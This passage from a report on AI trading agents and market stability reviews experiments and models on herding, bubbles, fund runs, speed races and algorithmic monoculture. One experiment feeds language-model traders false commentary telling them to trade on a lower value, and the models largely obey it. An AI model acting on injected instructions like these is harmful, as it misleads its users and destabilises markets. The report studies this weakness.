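Ross and colleagues then built a market for a single asset. Its value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after two thirds. Each market contained copies of one language model, noise traders who bought and sold at random, and a market maker with a fixed spread. The language models received a slightly inaccurate estimate of the asset's value.

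As language models replaced noise traders, pricing errors shrank steadily. With only language models trading, the results were:

| Model | Reaction to a price gap (λ) | Average pricing error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

The most capable of the three, Claude Sonnet 4.6, left the largest errors because it traded most cautiously. All three beat the noise traders, which isn't surprising because the models only had to compare the price with the estimate on the screen. Still, the result shows that similar traders can improve price discovery when their information is right.

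In the next test, every agent received eight pieces of market commentary in every round. When the commentary was generic and mixed, the models still tracked the value well. In the other version, all eight pieces claimed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower estimate. Suppose the value has just risen to 120 and the price is still 100. An agent that takes 25% off the displayed value gets 90, so it sells when it should buy.

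Every order moved the price towards value with the generic commentary, but with the false commentary, 68% of Gemini's orders did, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's. Pricing errors grew with the language models' share of the market. When only language models were trading, errors were five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone.

The mechanism is plausible, but the size of the effect in these tests is weak evidence of its size in real markets. The researchers ran each setting only three times, or five times in the test without commentary. The false commentary was also partly an instruction, so the test measured obedience as well as judgement. There was no human group for comparison, and people who believed the same commentary would have made the same trades. All the traders were language models, so there was nobody who knew the asset's true value and could buy it when it was underpriced.

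These models are also well behind the best available in late 2026. Better models might treat eight identical warnings in every round as suspicious. But Sonnet was the most capable model in the test and the most misled, perhaps because it was better at following instructions. Other work suggests that the weakness is real. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents based on language models, reports the Fin-Bias study's finding that models copy analyst ratings they are shown.

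The paper's market tests don't fully support its title. They compare only three models and never vary how similar the models are while holding everything else constant. They show that a falsehood does great damage when everybody believes it, but not that improving the models makes the damage worse.

### Traders that follow their own information

A Federal Reserve study, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Hansen and Lee repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals. Each trader receives a private clue about an asset's value, sees what earlier traders did, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. A trader herds by ignoring the clue and following the others.

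The researchers averaged the results of four language models, which based 61–97% of their decisions on their own clues, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. The models ignored their clues and reacted only to other people's trades in 0–9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. Even in those decisions, the models tended to trade against the crowd. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles caused by herding.

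This doesn't contradict the false-commentary result, because agents can make the same trades without herding. Suppose 100 agents always follow their own clues, so none of them herds, and a clue is right 70% of the time. If each agent has a separate clue, about 70 trade in the right direction and the majority is almost never wrong. If they all have the same clue, all 100 trade in the wrong direction 30% of the time.

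Real agents are closer to the second case. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a conference discussion of Hansen and Lee's paper, Liu points out that almost all the information available to AI is public and asks what would count as private. Liu also notes that the human results are from before 2009. The models may have avoided herding because finance professionals helped train them to avoid it.

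Their independence was also easy to disturb. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on how to maximise profit, the models sometimes followed others where this was profitable, though still reluctantly. A firm seeking profit would probably give similar guidance. In another version, a red clue meant the asset was probably worth a lot and a green clue meant it was probably worth little. The models then made very few rational decisions, apparently because they associate red with bad news. Many copies of a model could make this kind of mistake at once.

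*Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* (Song) tested shared information more directly. The agents looked up documents before trading cryptocurrencies on historical prices. They all had the same market data and risk limits and couldn't communicate. As the share of documents they had in common rose from none to all, the average correlation between their actions rose from 0.04 to 0.41, which shows that sharing documents is enough to make agents act more alike. Profits did not consistently improve. The experiment can't show a crash because historical prices don't react to the agents' trades.

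Agents may follow one another more when they have no information of their own. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* describes an experiment with ten models in which each agent began with one of two arbitrary options, saw what all the others had chosen and chose again. The groups drifted towards agreement. Neither option was better, so the agents had no private information favouring either one.

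### Bubbles without false news

Language models can also push prices far from value with no false news at all. In a laboratory market run by Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, six agents forecast the next price of an asset that pays an average dividend of 3 when the interest rate is 5%. Its value is therefore 3/0.05 = 60. The forecasts set the current price:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

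The price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60 and 193 if everyone forecasts 200, so a badly inflated forecast almost comes true. The agents earn more for accurate forecasts, and an agent that keeps forecasting 60 in a rising market earns nothing.

The researchers tested 15 models and counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the asset's value, for at least three periods.

| Who was forecasting | How often a bubble formed |
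|---|---|
| Six people, in an earlier experiment | 5 markets out of 6 |
| Six copies of o3, o3-mini, OLMO-Think or Qwen3-14B | Always |
| Six copies of Qwen3-32B | 40% of runs |
| Six copies of any of the other ten models | Never |
| Six different models | About half of 50 runs |

Only two of the six models in the mixed market formed bubbles when grouped with copies of themselves. The other four behaved differently when mixed with other models. Copies of Gemini 3 Flash always forecast exactly 60 when grouped together, but a single copy placed with five copies of Qwen3-14B soon began to predict their forecasts. It earned about 536 per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen copies, and the bubbles became sharper. GPT-5 Mini also switched to following the trend, but more cautiously, and it dampened the swings. Testing a model with copies of itself is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave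 with other models.

Mixing didn't remove shared errors either. In the mixed market, about 41% of the average squared forecast error was common to all six agents. In a market like this one, similar forecasts can come from watching the same price as well as from similar training.

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) had agents place orders rather than make forecasts, for a share worth 14. Each market contained 20 copies of one of 14 models. The price was typically wrong by about 11 with Llama 3.1 70B and by about 0.2 with the newer Llama 3.3 70B. If many traders used the same model, an update could change how they all trade, starting on the same day. In markets split evenly between two models, the errors were often between those of the two models alone, but for some pairs they were about as large as those of the worse model.

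Bubbles also grew when Ouyang and Sui told every agent to follow trends and sell to later buyers, and shrank when they told agents to concentrate on the share's value. They suggest that regulators could require instructions to concentrate on value. These instructions worked in a market where anyone could calculate the value from the dividend and the interest rate. Nobody knows the true value of a real company, and giving every trader the same instruction could lead them all to make the same errors.

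Two earlier studies found calmer markets. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that most models kept prices near value and produced weaker bubbles than people do. The models' final portfolios also varied less in value than people's. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) also found less variety among language models than among people. The choice of models probably explains much of the difference, because in Saxena and colleagues' tests the weakest and strongest models formed no bubbles. Bubbles formed with the models in between, which could extrapolate a trend but didn't stick to the asset's value.

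### Thirty copies of one model deciding whether to withdraw

Copies of the same model don't always act alike. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, studied withdrawals from an investment fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom could leave early. An investor who leaves gets 1. The fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay those who leave, so an investor who stays gets

2θ × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*)

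where θ measures the strength of the fund's investments and *W* is the number who leave. If θ is 0.6 and nobody else leaves, staying pays 1.20. If 20 others leave, it pays exactly 1. If all 29 others leave, it pays only 0.79. Each investor should therefore stay if most others will stay, and leave if most others will leave.

The researchers gave 30 copies of the DeepSeek R1 model the same prompt, with the randomness setting at zero. When θ was below 0.5, all of them left, and when it was above about 0.77, all of them stayed, since those choices were best whatever the others did. Between those values, some copies left and others stayed. Some copies' reasoning assumed that the rest would choose the outcome that was best for everyone, while other copies' reasoning assumed the worst. Tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to make their reasoning diverge.

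The copies became more consistent when each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. They all reasoned that investors would leave if their estimates fell below some threshold. With θ at 0.55, 16 copies left and 14 stayed because their estimates differed, not because they reasoned differently.

In the same game, Q-learning programs coordinated well when payoffs were certain. But when the fund could fail outright, most of them learned to leave even if its prospects were good. A few failures lowered their estimate of the payoff from staying, and they then rarely tried it again. The language models calculated the average payoff and hardly changed their behaviour. Anand and colleagues conclude that the type of AI matters for financial stability, although they tested only one language model in the main experiment.

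Lopez-Lira's simulated markets mix language-model traders with value investors, momentum traders and market makers. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that similar prompts there, by contrast, produced correlated behaviour that could affect stability. The two findings are compatible if how similarly the traders behave depends on how much the prompt leaves open. A prompt with instructions on how to trade leaves little room for disagreement, whereas the fund prompt gave the payoffs but no way to predict the other investors.

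### Why the experiments give different answers

The studies differ in what the traders share and in what would count as a bad result.

| Study | What the traders shared | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, false commentary | The model, the estimate of value and the commentary | Pricing error |
| Hansen and Lee | The instructions and the record of trades, but not the clues | Whether traders ignored their own clues |
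| Song | Market data and anywhere from none to all of the documents | Correlation of actions |
| Saxena and colleagues | Past prices, the dividend and the interest rate | Bubbles caused by forecasts |
| Anand and colleagues | The model and, in one version, all the information | How many investors withdrew |

Differences in the information given to agents explain the biggest apparent conflict between the findings. Hansen and Lee gave each agent a separate clue, so an agent that trusted its own information made the group more accurate. Ross and colleagues gave every agent the same false commentary, so trusting it made the group less accurate. The same tendency to rely on the information provided could have produced both results.

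Bubbles depend on whether following other traders is profitable. It usually wasn't in Hansen and Lee's main experiment, but it was in the forecasting market, and capable models inferred this. Agents in the commentary experiment saw an estimate of the value in every round, which gave them an obvious reference point until the commentary discredited it.

Agreement is also more likely when a problem has one good answer. The copies of DeepSeek R1 agreed when leaving or staying was clearly best and split when the right choice depended on what the other copies did. A panic may be more like the second case, so the high correlations in Ross and colleagues' panel might not apply to it. But investors in a panic also read the same headlines, which could give them the shared expectation that the copies lacked.

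None of these experiments used live trading. The survey found no study that applied standard measures of herding to AI agents in real markets, so nobody can yet say which result is most typical.

### Shared models or shared risk rules

Crashes also depend on what traders do after prices have started to fall. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated apps that use language models to manage small investors' portfolios. Kohli, an independent researcher working alone, also chose how to calibrate the simulation, and there are no data on real trading by such apps to check it against. Its agents follow rules and aren't language models. Kohli took the correlation between different companies' models from Ross and colleagues, so the two studies aren't independent evidence on how alike the models are.

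Kohli asks how many independent investors would produce as much shared variation as a very large number of these agents. The answer is

1 / {(1 − *h*) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)*H*]}

Here ρ is the correlation between different providers' models, *H* is the chance that two clients use the same provider, and *h* is the share of the variation in agents' views that comes from each client's own circumstances. Kohli sets ρ at 0.48 and *h* at 0.4. One provider has about 80% of worldwide chatbot use, which makes *H* about 0.66.

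| Provider shares | *h* | Effective number of investors |
|---|---|---|
| As in consumer chatbots | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| As in business use | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| Perfectly diverse | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| As in consumer chatbots | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| As in consumer chatbots | 0.9 | 12 |

The estimate of about two investors is therefore sensitive to the assumed value of *h*. The last two rows use the lowest and highest values that Kohli tries elsewhere in the study. General chatbot use may also be a poor guide to which models investors would trust with their money.

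Yet when Kohli varied how concentrated the providers were, market-wide selling didn't increase. If a million agents prefer one bank's shares to another's, they sell the second and buy the first, and the index hardly moves. For the whole market to fall, the agents must move from shares into cash together. In the simulation, risk rules make them do this. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when volatility rises, and 30% halve their holdings once the client has lost 15%. The agents check these rules every day and trade at once.

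Kohli found that in the worst 1% of cases, the agents' selling pushed the index down over five days by 0.62% when they managed 1% of the market and by 2.16% when they managed 15%. Losses grew more slowly than adoption, mainly because Kohli assumes that price impact rises with the square root of the amount sold. Meng and Chen's model predicts that losses grow faster than adoption. Agents that checked and traded continuously caused 1.5 to 1.9 times as much damage as older automated advisers that reviewed each client monthly on staggered dates.

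The remedies had very different effects:

| Remedy | Change in worst-case selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular model providers | No measurable change |
| More advice based on each client's circumstances | +3% to +6% |
| Random noise in each agent's views | 0% to +12% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| Spreading each trade over ten days | −36% |
| Giving clients' risk rules different settings | −52% |
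| A cap on the agents' trading after a surge | −27% to −59% |
| Five-day trades, different settings and a cap together | −63% |

The combined remedy had no measurable cost for clients. Noise cost them up to 2.3% a year because the agents traded far more. The tightest cap was in force on 54% of days, which is too often for an emergency measure. The cap in the combined remedy applied on fewer than 1% of days because the other two changes had already reduced the rush to sell.

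The best remedy also depended on the rule. Giving agents different settings cut selling by 65% when they all reacted to volatility, but made no clear difference when they all reacted to losses. Spreading trades over five days worked better for loss rules, cutting selling by 34%. Volatility rules use a signal that all clients see at once, so it helps if clients react at different levels. Loss rules already trigger at different times because clients hold different amounts in shares, but each one causes a large sale, which does less damage when spread out.

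Kohli also replayed past crises with the agents added. If the agents had managed 10% of the market, the fall in early 2020 would have been about 8.6 percentage points deeper, or 2.5 points deeper with the combined remedy. In 2008, the market's lowest point would have been slightly higher, because the agents sold early and started buying again before the market reached it. The simulation includes no investors who anticipate the forced selling and buy the cheap shares or sell first, so these figures could be too high or too low.

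### Whether to diversify the models or the rules

Ross and colleagues argue that using more providers wouldn't address the main cause of shared behaviour, because capable models resemble one another whoever makes them. They add that each trader wants the most capable model even if the market would be safer with more variety, which is a systemic externality. But their theory allows for some benefit from variety. They split the remainder into a part shared by everyone, a part specific to each agent and a part shared within a model family, and mixing families reduces the last of these. They didn't test how much this would help, since each of their markets contained only one model.

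Kohli found one case in which more providers helped a great deal. When false information reached the agents through a single provider, the damage depended on how many clients that provider had:

| Who received the false information | Largest fall in the market |
|---|---|
| A provider with 80% of clients | 1.05% |
| A provider with 40% of clients | 0.67% |
| One of ten equal providers | 0.19% |
| Every provider | 1.2–1.3% |

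Having many providers limits the harm when one of them fails or someone tampers with its data, but not when they all rely on the same false report. Song's results suggest that having agents read different sources would help, but this could slow price discovery when a report is true. When every provider received the same false report, Kohli's combined remedy cut the damage by about half without limiting what the agents read.

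Kohli also says that model diversity reduces crowding in individual shares, but the simulation supports this only modestly. Ten equal providers reduced these price distortions by about 5% when agents traded on strong views, and made no clear difference when their views were weaker. Basing more of the advice on each client's circumstances reduced the distortions by 10–15%.

The case for diversifying the rules is stronger, but it partly reflects how Kohli built the simulation. The agents' views were mostly about which shares to prefer, so agreement among the agents could hardly cause a general sell-off. If every model concluded that a recession was coming, their clients might all move into cash even without a risk rule. The false report sent to every provider had much the same effect.

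Kohli also treats the risk rules as separate from the models. But an app's developers might ask a language model to write the rules, or a client might ask one when to sell. If the model recommends selling after a 15% loss to everyone who asks, developers and clients who use the same model will get the same rule. Using different models could then be one way to get different rules.

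## How economists weigh accurate prices against crash risk

To decide how much crash risk to accept for more accurate prices, economists need some idea of what accuracy is worth. Traders' profits are a poor guide. A trader will pay a lot to learn something first, but much of the gain may come from whoever is on the other side of the trade.

### Information that benefits only its owner

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, distinguished foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge means learning early what everyone will find out anyway, such as tomorrow's weather. Discovery means finding something that would otherwise stay hidden, such as a property of a material.

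Hirshleifer's main example is an economy in which corn is the only good and everyone is alike. Next year each person will have either 200 units of corn (a good year, with probability 60%) or 80 units (a bad year, with probability 40%). People can trade claims that pay one unit only in a good year, or only in a bad year. A good-year claim costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and a bad-year claim costs 0.5.

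Suppose only one person learns that the year will be good. They sell 80 bad-year claims, which are about to become worthless, for 40 units and use the money to buy 133 good-year claims. They end up with 333 units instead of 200, and the extra 133 come from other people. If everyone had learned this at once, prices would have changed and each person would still have had 200 units. One person would therefore pay a lot to be the only one with the forecast, but the community as a whole should pay nothing for it.

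Information can create value when people can use it to change what they produce. Suppose each person can give up one unit of corn today for 2.5 extra units next year, but must choose whether the extra corn arrives in a good year or a bad one. At the original prices, the bad-year investment is worth 1.25 and the good-year investment 0.75, so everyone chooses the bad-year one. A public forecast of a good year would make everyone switch, and each person would have 2.5 more units to eat. But if only one person has the forecast, that person still makes the bad-year investment, because claims to bad-year corn sell for more, and uses the proceeds to buy claims to good-year corn. That person gets richer, but production doesn't improve.

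Some of the benefit of private foreknowledge reaches other people, because informed trading moves prices and an informed trader who has already bought has a reason to publicise the news. Hirshleifer still concluded that people have too much incentive to produce it.

The social value of foreknowledge depends on whether anyone can do something useful with the information before it becomes public. A program that reads a headline a millisecond before its rivals has foreknowledge. So does an analyst who finds out that a company's new contract will lose money, since the company will eventually report the loss. But the analyst may find out months early, when a bank can still refuse the company a loan.

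### Prices that improve decisions

A company gets no money when investors trade its existing shares with one another. In *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, Bond, Edmans and Goldstein (2012) argue that this trading affects the rest of the economy mainly because prices carry information. Managers, lenders and regulators learn from prices, and companies tie managers' pay to them. Some people may also follow prices irrationally.

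Managers can learn from share prices, for example when they bid for another company. They know their own company best, but they may know less about the target, its industry or its customers. If the bidder's share price falls when they announce the bid, they may cancel it because they think investors have noticed a problem. Bond and colleagues cite evidence by Luo that managers do learn from the market this way.

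Some economists distinguish forecasting price efficiency, which is how well a price predicts a company's value, from revelatory price efficiency, which is how much the price reveals that helps people make better decisions. A price can predict value very well but do little to improve decisions. Suppose a company is worth 100 without a new project, and the project is equally likely to add 20 or lose 30, for an average loss of 5.

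| What investors do | What the managers do | Average value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody researches the project | Reject it | 100 |
| Investors research it and trade on the results | Accept it only if the price signals that it is good | 110 |

A small pricing error *s* isn't enough to make a market useful. In an example based on a model by Dow and Gorton, which Bond and colleagues describe, the price without research is 100 and the company is worth exactly 100. The forecast is perfect, but the company misses a good project half the time.

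Most measures of informativeness, including the price jump ratio, test how well prices forecast. The long-run study by Bai and colleagues came closer to testing how useful prices are for making decisions. They also found that US share prices had become better predictors of companies' investment, and that investment had become a better predictor of their later cash flows. They interpret this as a rise in revelatory efficiency, but it could also mean that managers and investors were both learning more from the same outside sources.

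### Whether a millisecond can matter

Krugman's objection to fast trading applies here, since getting a price right a millisecond sooner is unlikely to change a decision about a factory or a takeover. Suppose 50 pieces of news a day each leave a share price out of date for one second. A manager who checks the price at a random moment in a 6.5-hour trading day has about a 0.2% chance of seeing a stale price. Faster trading could cut that chance almost to zero, but this would matter little to a manager planning a factory, who will check the price more than once.

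Speed could help companies indirectly by making their shares cheaper to trade. Investors accept lower returns on shares that are easy to sell, so companies can raise money more cheaply. But if each trade costs half a basis point less and the average investor buys and sells once a year, the return that investors demand falls by only about 0.01 percentage points, for example from 8% to 7.99%. This could add up to a lot of money across a whole economy, but it is unlikely to change many companies' plans.

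### Why firms buy too much speed

Firms may spend more on speed than it is worth to society because part of what they gain is someone else's loss. Suppose two firms compete for $10 million a year in profits from trading against stale quotes, and a faster data link costs $3 million a year. If one firm is faster, it gets all the profits; otherwise, the two split them equally.

| | Rival stays slow | Rival buys the link |
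|---|---|---|
| Firm stays slow | $5 million | 0 |
| Firm buys the link | $7 million | $2 million |

Each firm does better by buying the link whatever its rival does, so both buy it. The links cost $6 million a year, and neither firm gains an advantage over the other. Each makes $2 million instead of $5 million.

In the model in *Equilibrium Fast Trading* (Biais, Foucault and Moinas, 2015), speed helps investors find good quotes when trading is split across many exchanges. But fast traders also see market information first, which exposes slower traders to adverse selection. Institutions invest too much in speed because they don't take into account the losses this causes other traders. Biais and colleagues also wrote, in an earlier version of the paper, that investment can come in waves as institutions buy speed just to keep up with each other.

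A complete ban on fast trading would lose the benefits of speed, and in the model of Biais and colleagues it is worse than having separate markets for fast and slow traders. The best outcome in the model is a single market for both, with a tax on investment in speed. In the two-firm example, any tax above $2 million a year would make the link unprofitable, but the tax in the model would leave some investment in place because part of it is useful.

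Sánchez Serrano describes a model by Hoffmann in which fast traders leave everyone else worse off and lower total welfare, compared with a market where everyone trades at the same speed. In another model, by Pagnotta and Philippon, exchanges compete for investors who value speed, and a regulator would want to set a minimum speed but no maximum. The models differ largely over whether investors benefit from trading sooner in itself or only from being faster than someone else. When the difference is a few microseconds, it seems much more likely that they benefit only from being faster than someone else.

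### Measuring races in London

Ordinary market data record only the winners of a race to trade, because a failed order never changes the order book. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) also identifies the losers, using about 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including the exchange's replies to orders and cancellations that came too late. The data cover trading in the shares of the 350 largest UK companies over 43 trading days in autumn 2015.

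They defined a race as two or more traders trying to act on the same share at the same price at almost the same moment, with some succeeding and some failing. Typically, a quote is out of date, several programs try to trade against it, and its owner may be trying to cancel it. For the 100 largest companies, they found:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per share per day | 537, or about one a minute |
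| Most common winning margin | 5–10 millionths of a second |
| Share of trading volume | 22% |
| Average value of winning | About £2, or just over half a tick |

Six firms won 82% of races. They took about 80% of the liquidity taken in races but provided only 42% of it, so much of their profit came from slower firms. Races were so close that in about 4% of them, small random delays inside the exchange's system gave the win to a firm whose message had arrived slightly after the first loser's.

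Aquilina and colleagues divided race profits by the volume traded outside races and got a cost of 0.53 basis points, compared with an average effective spread of just over 3 basis points. They conclude that ending the races, for example by matching orders in frequent batches, would make liquidity about 17% cheaper. Budish, a coauthor, had already proposed such batch auctions, so the researchers were not neutral about the remedy.

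They estimate that the races are worth about £60 million a year in UK shares and $5 billion in shares worldwide. The global figure ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending mainly on how close together orders must arrive to count as a race. They extrapolated it from nine weeks of trading in one country, and it leaves out futures, bonds and currencies.

The $5 billion is what the winners take, not what society loses. If a firm wins £2 from a market maker, the money is transferred rather than wasted. The waste is what firms spend on links, chips and engineers to win the race. If competition drives that spending up to $5 billion, the whole amount is wasted. But only six firms win most races, so they probably keep some of it as profit.

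### A better algorithm that leaves everyone worse off

An algorithm can be accurate for each user without making the group's decisions accurate, even when there is no crash. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this with a model of two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

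One version uses the Mallows model, in which the probability of a ranking is proportional to

φ⁻ᵈ

where *d* is the number of pairs of candidates in the wrong order and a higher φ means more accuracy. Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to any firm, and φ is 2 for the human evaluators and 2.17 for the algorithm. The evaluators then put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. A firm that doesn't yet know whether it will hire first can expect a candidate worth:

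| | Rival uses a person | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a person | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm does better using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both firms use it, each gets 61.8 on average, compared with 62.1 if both had relied on people. The firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own evaluator might have found a good candidate whom the algorithm had underrated.

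The same thing could happen when funds research shares. If two funds use the same model, both will pick the same underpriced share, and the second may find that the first has already bought enough to correct the price. A fund with slightly worse but independent analysts might have corrected a different price. The analogy with the hiring model is loose, because that model has no prices and a fund can buy many shares.

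The losses in these models are often small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with three firms and four candidates, the average value was 0.551 when the firms used the algorithm and 0.552 when they used people. In another, welfare was about 4% lower. In some other ranking models, sharing an algorithm made no difference or helped. A much more accurate algorithm also makes up for the lost variety.

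Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved that in a more general version of the model, firms acting in their own interest always achieve at least half of the best possible total. The proof compares the firms' actual choices with the best possible ones and considers two cases:

1. If other firms have already hired candidates who make up half of the best total, that half counts towards the actual total.
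2. Otherwise, more than half of the best total is still available to firms that change their source of advice. Since no firm wants to change, they must already be doing at least that well.

Kleinberg and colleagues find this reassuring, but it is less reassuring for finance because the proof assumes that no candidate has a negative value, and a bad trade can lose money. Kleinberg and Raghavan had pointed out that if values can be negative, a shared algorithm can turn a positive total into a negative one.

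Raghavan has since become more relaxed about shared algorithms. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that most objections to shared algorithms fail, but accept that relying on one algorithm can waste information. They suggest combining many different algorithms into one for everybody to use as a possible remedy, but doubt this is practical. A market price already combines traders' opinions in a similar way, though this works well only if traders still form their own.

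### A break-even sum

A simple sum shows how large a rise in crash risk would cancel a given saving on trading. Suppose faster trading saves investors 0.5 basis points on $100 trillion of trades a year, which comes to $5 billion. If a financial crisis costs $500 billion, a rise of one percentage point in the yearly chance of a crisis also costs $5 billion on average. In general,

break-even rise in yearly chance = saving per dollar traded × yearly trading / cost of a crisis

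The inputs are illustrative. Aquilina and colleagues say racing costs investors about half a basis point, so that figure is a realistic size for a change in trading costs, but it is not an estimate of how much investors save from faster trading.

| Saving, in basis points | Yearly trading | Cost of a crisis | Break-even rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $100 trillion | $500 billion | 1 |
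| 0.17 | $100 trillion | $500 billion | 0.34 |
| 2 | $100 trillion | $500 billion | 4 |
| 0.5 | $200 trillion | $500 billion | 2 |
| 0.5 | $100 trillion | $50 billion | 10 |
| 0.5 | $100 trillion | $5 trillion | 0.1 |

The second row uses the fall in the effective spread for large stocks when the New York Stock Exchange automated its quotes. The result depends most on the cost of a crisis, because that cost varies more than the other inputs. US shares recovered most of their Flash Crash losses within the hour, so the lasting cost was far smaller than the initial loss. A crash that bankrupts lenders could cost trillions, so even a tiny increase in its probability would outweigh the savings from narrower spreads.

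Narrower spreads are also partly a transfer, because the half a basis point an investor saves is income a market maker loses. Society gains if market making uses fewer resources, as when computers replaced clerks, or if cheaper trading leads to worthwhile trades that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Suppose the only social gain comes from trading growing by 5%, or $5 trillion. The average gain on the new trades is about half the saving, or 0.25 basis points, which comes to $125 million. The break-even rise is then only 0.025 percentage points.

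The cost of the crisis should likewise include only lasting damage, such as lost output and jobs. But these losses come when many people are already poorer, so each dollar lost may matter more than a dollar saved in a normal year.

Economists can't tell from experience whether the risk has risen by this much. If the yearly chance of a crisis is 2%, the probability of getting through 15 years without one is 74%, and at 3% it is still 63%. So fifteen calm years would be only weak evidence that the risk hadn't risen by a percentage point.

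### What economists conclude

The UK Government Office for Science supported algorithmic trading with reservations in its Foresight project, which involved more than 150 academics and other experts. It reported that trading had become cheaper for both small and large investors and that there was no direct evidence that high-frequency trading had increased volatility. But it saw a greater risk that liquidity would disappear from time to time, partly because the new market makers have little capital. It also warned of "normalisation of deviance", in which people get used to small crashes until a disastrous one happens. It wanted regulators to deal with instability without losing the benefits of algorithmic trading.

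Linton and Mahmoodzadeh reach almost the same conclusion in their 2018 survey, that fast trading may have several benefits but can cause instability in specific circumstances. Their judgement isn't fully independent, since Linton was one of the experts who oversaw the Foresight project. In a later review, Sánchez Serrano puts more emphasis on systemic risk, writing that problems such as adverse selection and herding existed before high-frequency trading but that speed may make them worse.

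Joseph Stiglitz, whose work with Grossman explained why research needs imperfect prices, argued in *Tapping the Brakes* (2014) for slower trading. Two of his reasons were that trading programs can discourage research and that volatile markets take up managers' time. He concluded that less active markets could be both safer and more useful. In an interview at the Atlanta Fed's *2014 Financial Markets Conference*, he said that markets can be "hyperactive" and should serve the rest of the economy.

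Economists writing about AI in 2025 and 2026 have mostly asked whether traders will behave alike. Hansen and Lee's experiments suggested that AI advice could reduce herding, while Meng and Chen's model predicts larger losses in extreme events. Dou and colleagues' simulations raise the possibility that learning programs make prices less accurate as well as less stable, in which case there would be no trade-off.

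Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues take a middle position in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2026). They expect AI to bring substantial benefits but worry that firms will rely on a few similar models, trust them too much and react too fast for anyone to intervene. They add that models trained on past data may be poor at predicting rare events. For now, they think it is probably enough to adjust existing rules, starting with how much capital and cash financial firms must hold.

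Cecchetti and colleagues also report that AI's economic benefits are uncertain. One estimate is that AI will raise US productivity growth by 0.05–0.06 percentage points a year, while another study's median is 0.7. Even the higher figure would do little to justify AI trading, because most of the gains would come from other uses of AI.

### The premises that divide them

Economists disagree partly because they compare today's markets with different alternatives. The surveys mostly compare them with slower markets run by people, and trading is clearly cheaper now. Critics of the speed race compare them with equally automated markets that don't reward being a few microseconds faster. Both sides can be right. Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come by the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds, so ending the race might sacrifice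 little of the benefit.

Economists also disagree about what counts as a benefit. The surveys treat narrower spreads and faster price discovery as improvements in themselves. Hirshleifer's reasoning implies that faster price discovery has no social value unless it changes what people do, and that a narrower spread is partly a transfer. The benefits of speed then look much smaller, even when the measurements are the same.

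Economists still disagree about what to assume when evidence on crashes is scarce. The Foresight project looked for direct evidence of harm and found little, so it favoured targeted rules. In his slides *Tapping on the Brakes* (2014), Stiglitz starts from a theorem that markets with incomplete information are generally inefficient, so a profitable trade needn't benefit society. An economist who starts from that theorem will want evidence that faster trading is useful before accepting even a small increase in crash risk, while one who starts from the measured fall in trading costs will want evidence of danger before slowing trading down.

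## What rules that halt, slow or tax trading have done

Regulators and exchanges have tried many ways of halting, slowing or taxing trading. Some of these rules started or ended on a single day, which let researchers compare the market before and after. A few calmed markets, but others made trading more expensive or sped up the falls they were meant to stop.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts or limits trading after a price move of a set size. It is meant to interrupt the feedback in which falling prices cause more selling. A pause gives buyers time to find cash and lets traders check whether a fall reflects news or a faulty program. But during the halt nobody can sell, and traders have no new prices to learn from.

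The main US circuit breaker halts all share trading when the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close. If the index closed at 5,000, it works like this:

| Fall from previous close | Index level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4,650 | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | 4,350 | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | 4,000 | The market closes for the day |

The first two levels cause a halt only before 3:25 p.m. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the rule dates from 1988, and before 2020 the market triggered it only once, on 27 October 1997. The limits then were fixed numbers of points on the Dow Jones index, and a fall of just 4.54% stopped trading at 2:36 p.m. Trading resumed half an hour later, and within 24 minutes prices reached the second limit, which closed the market early. Regulators later switched to percentages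 and set the limits much further apart.

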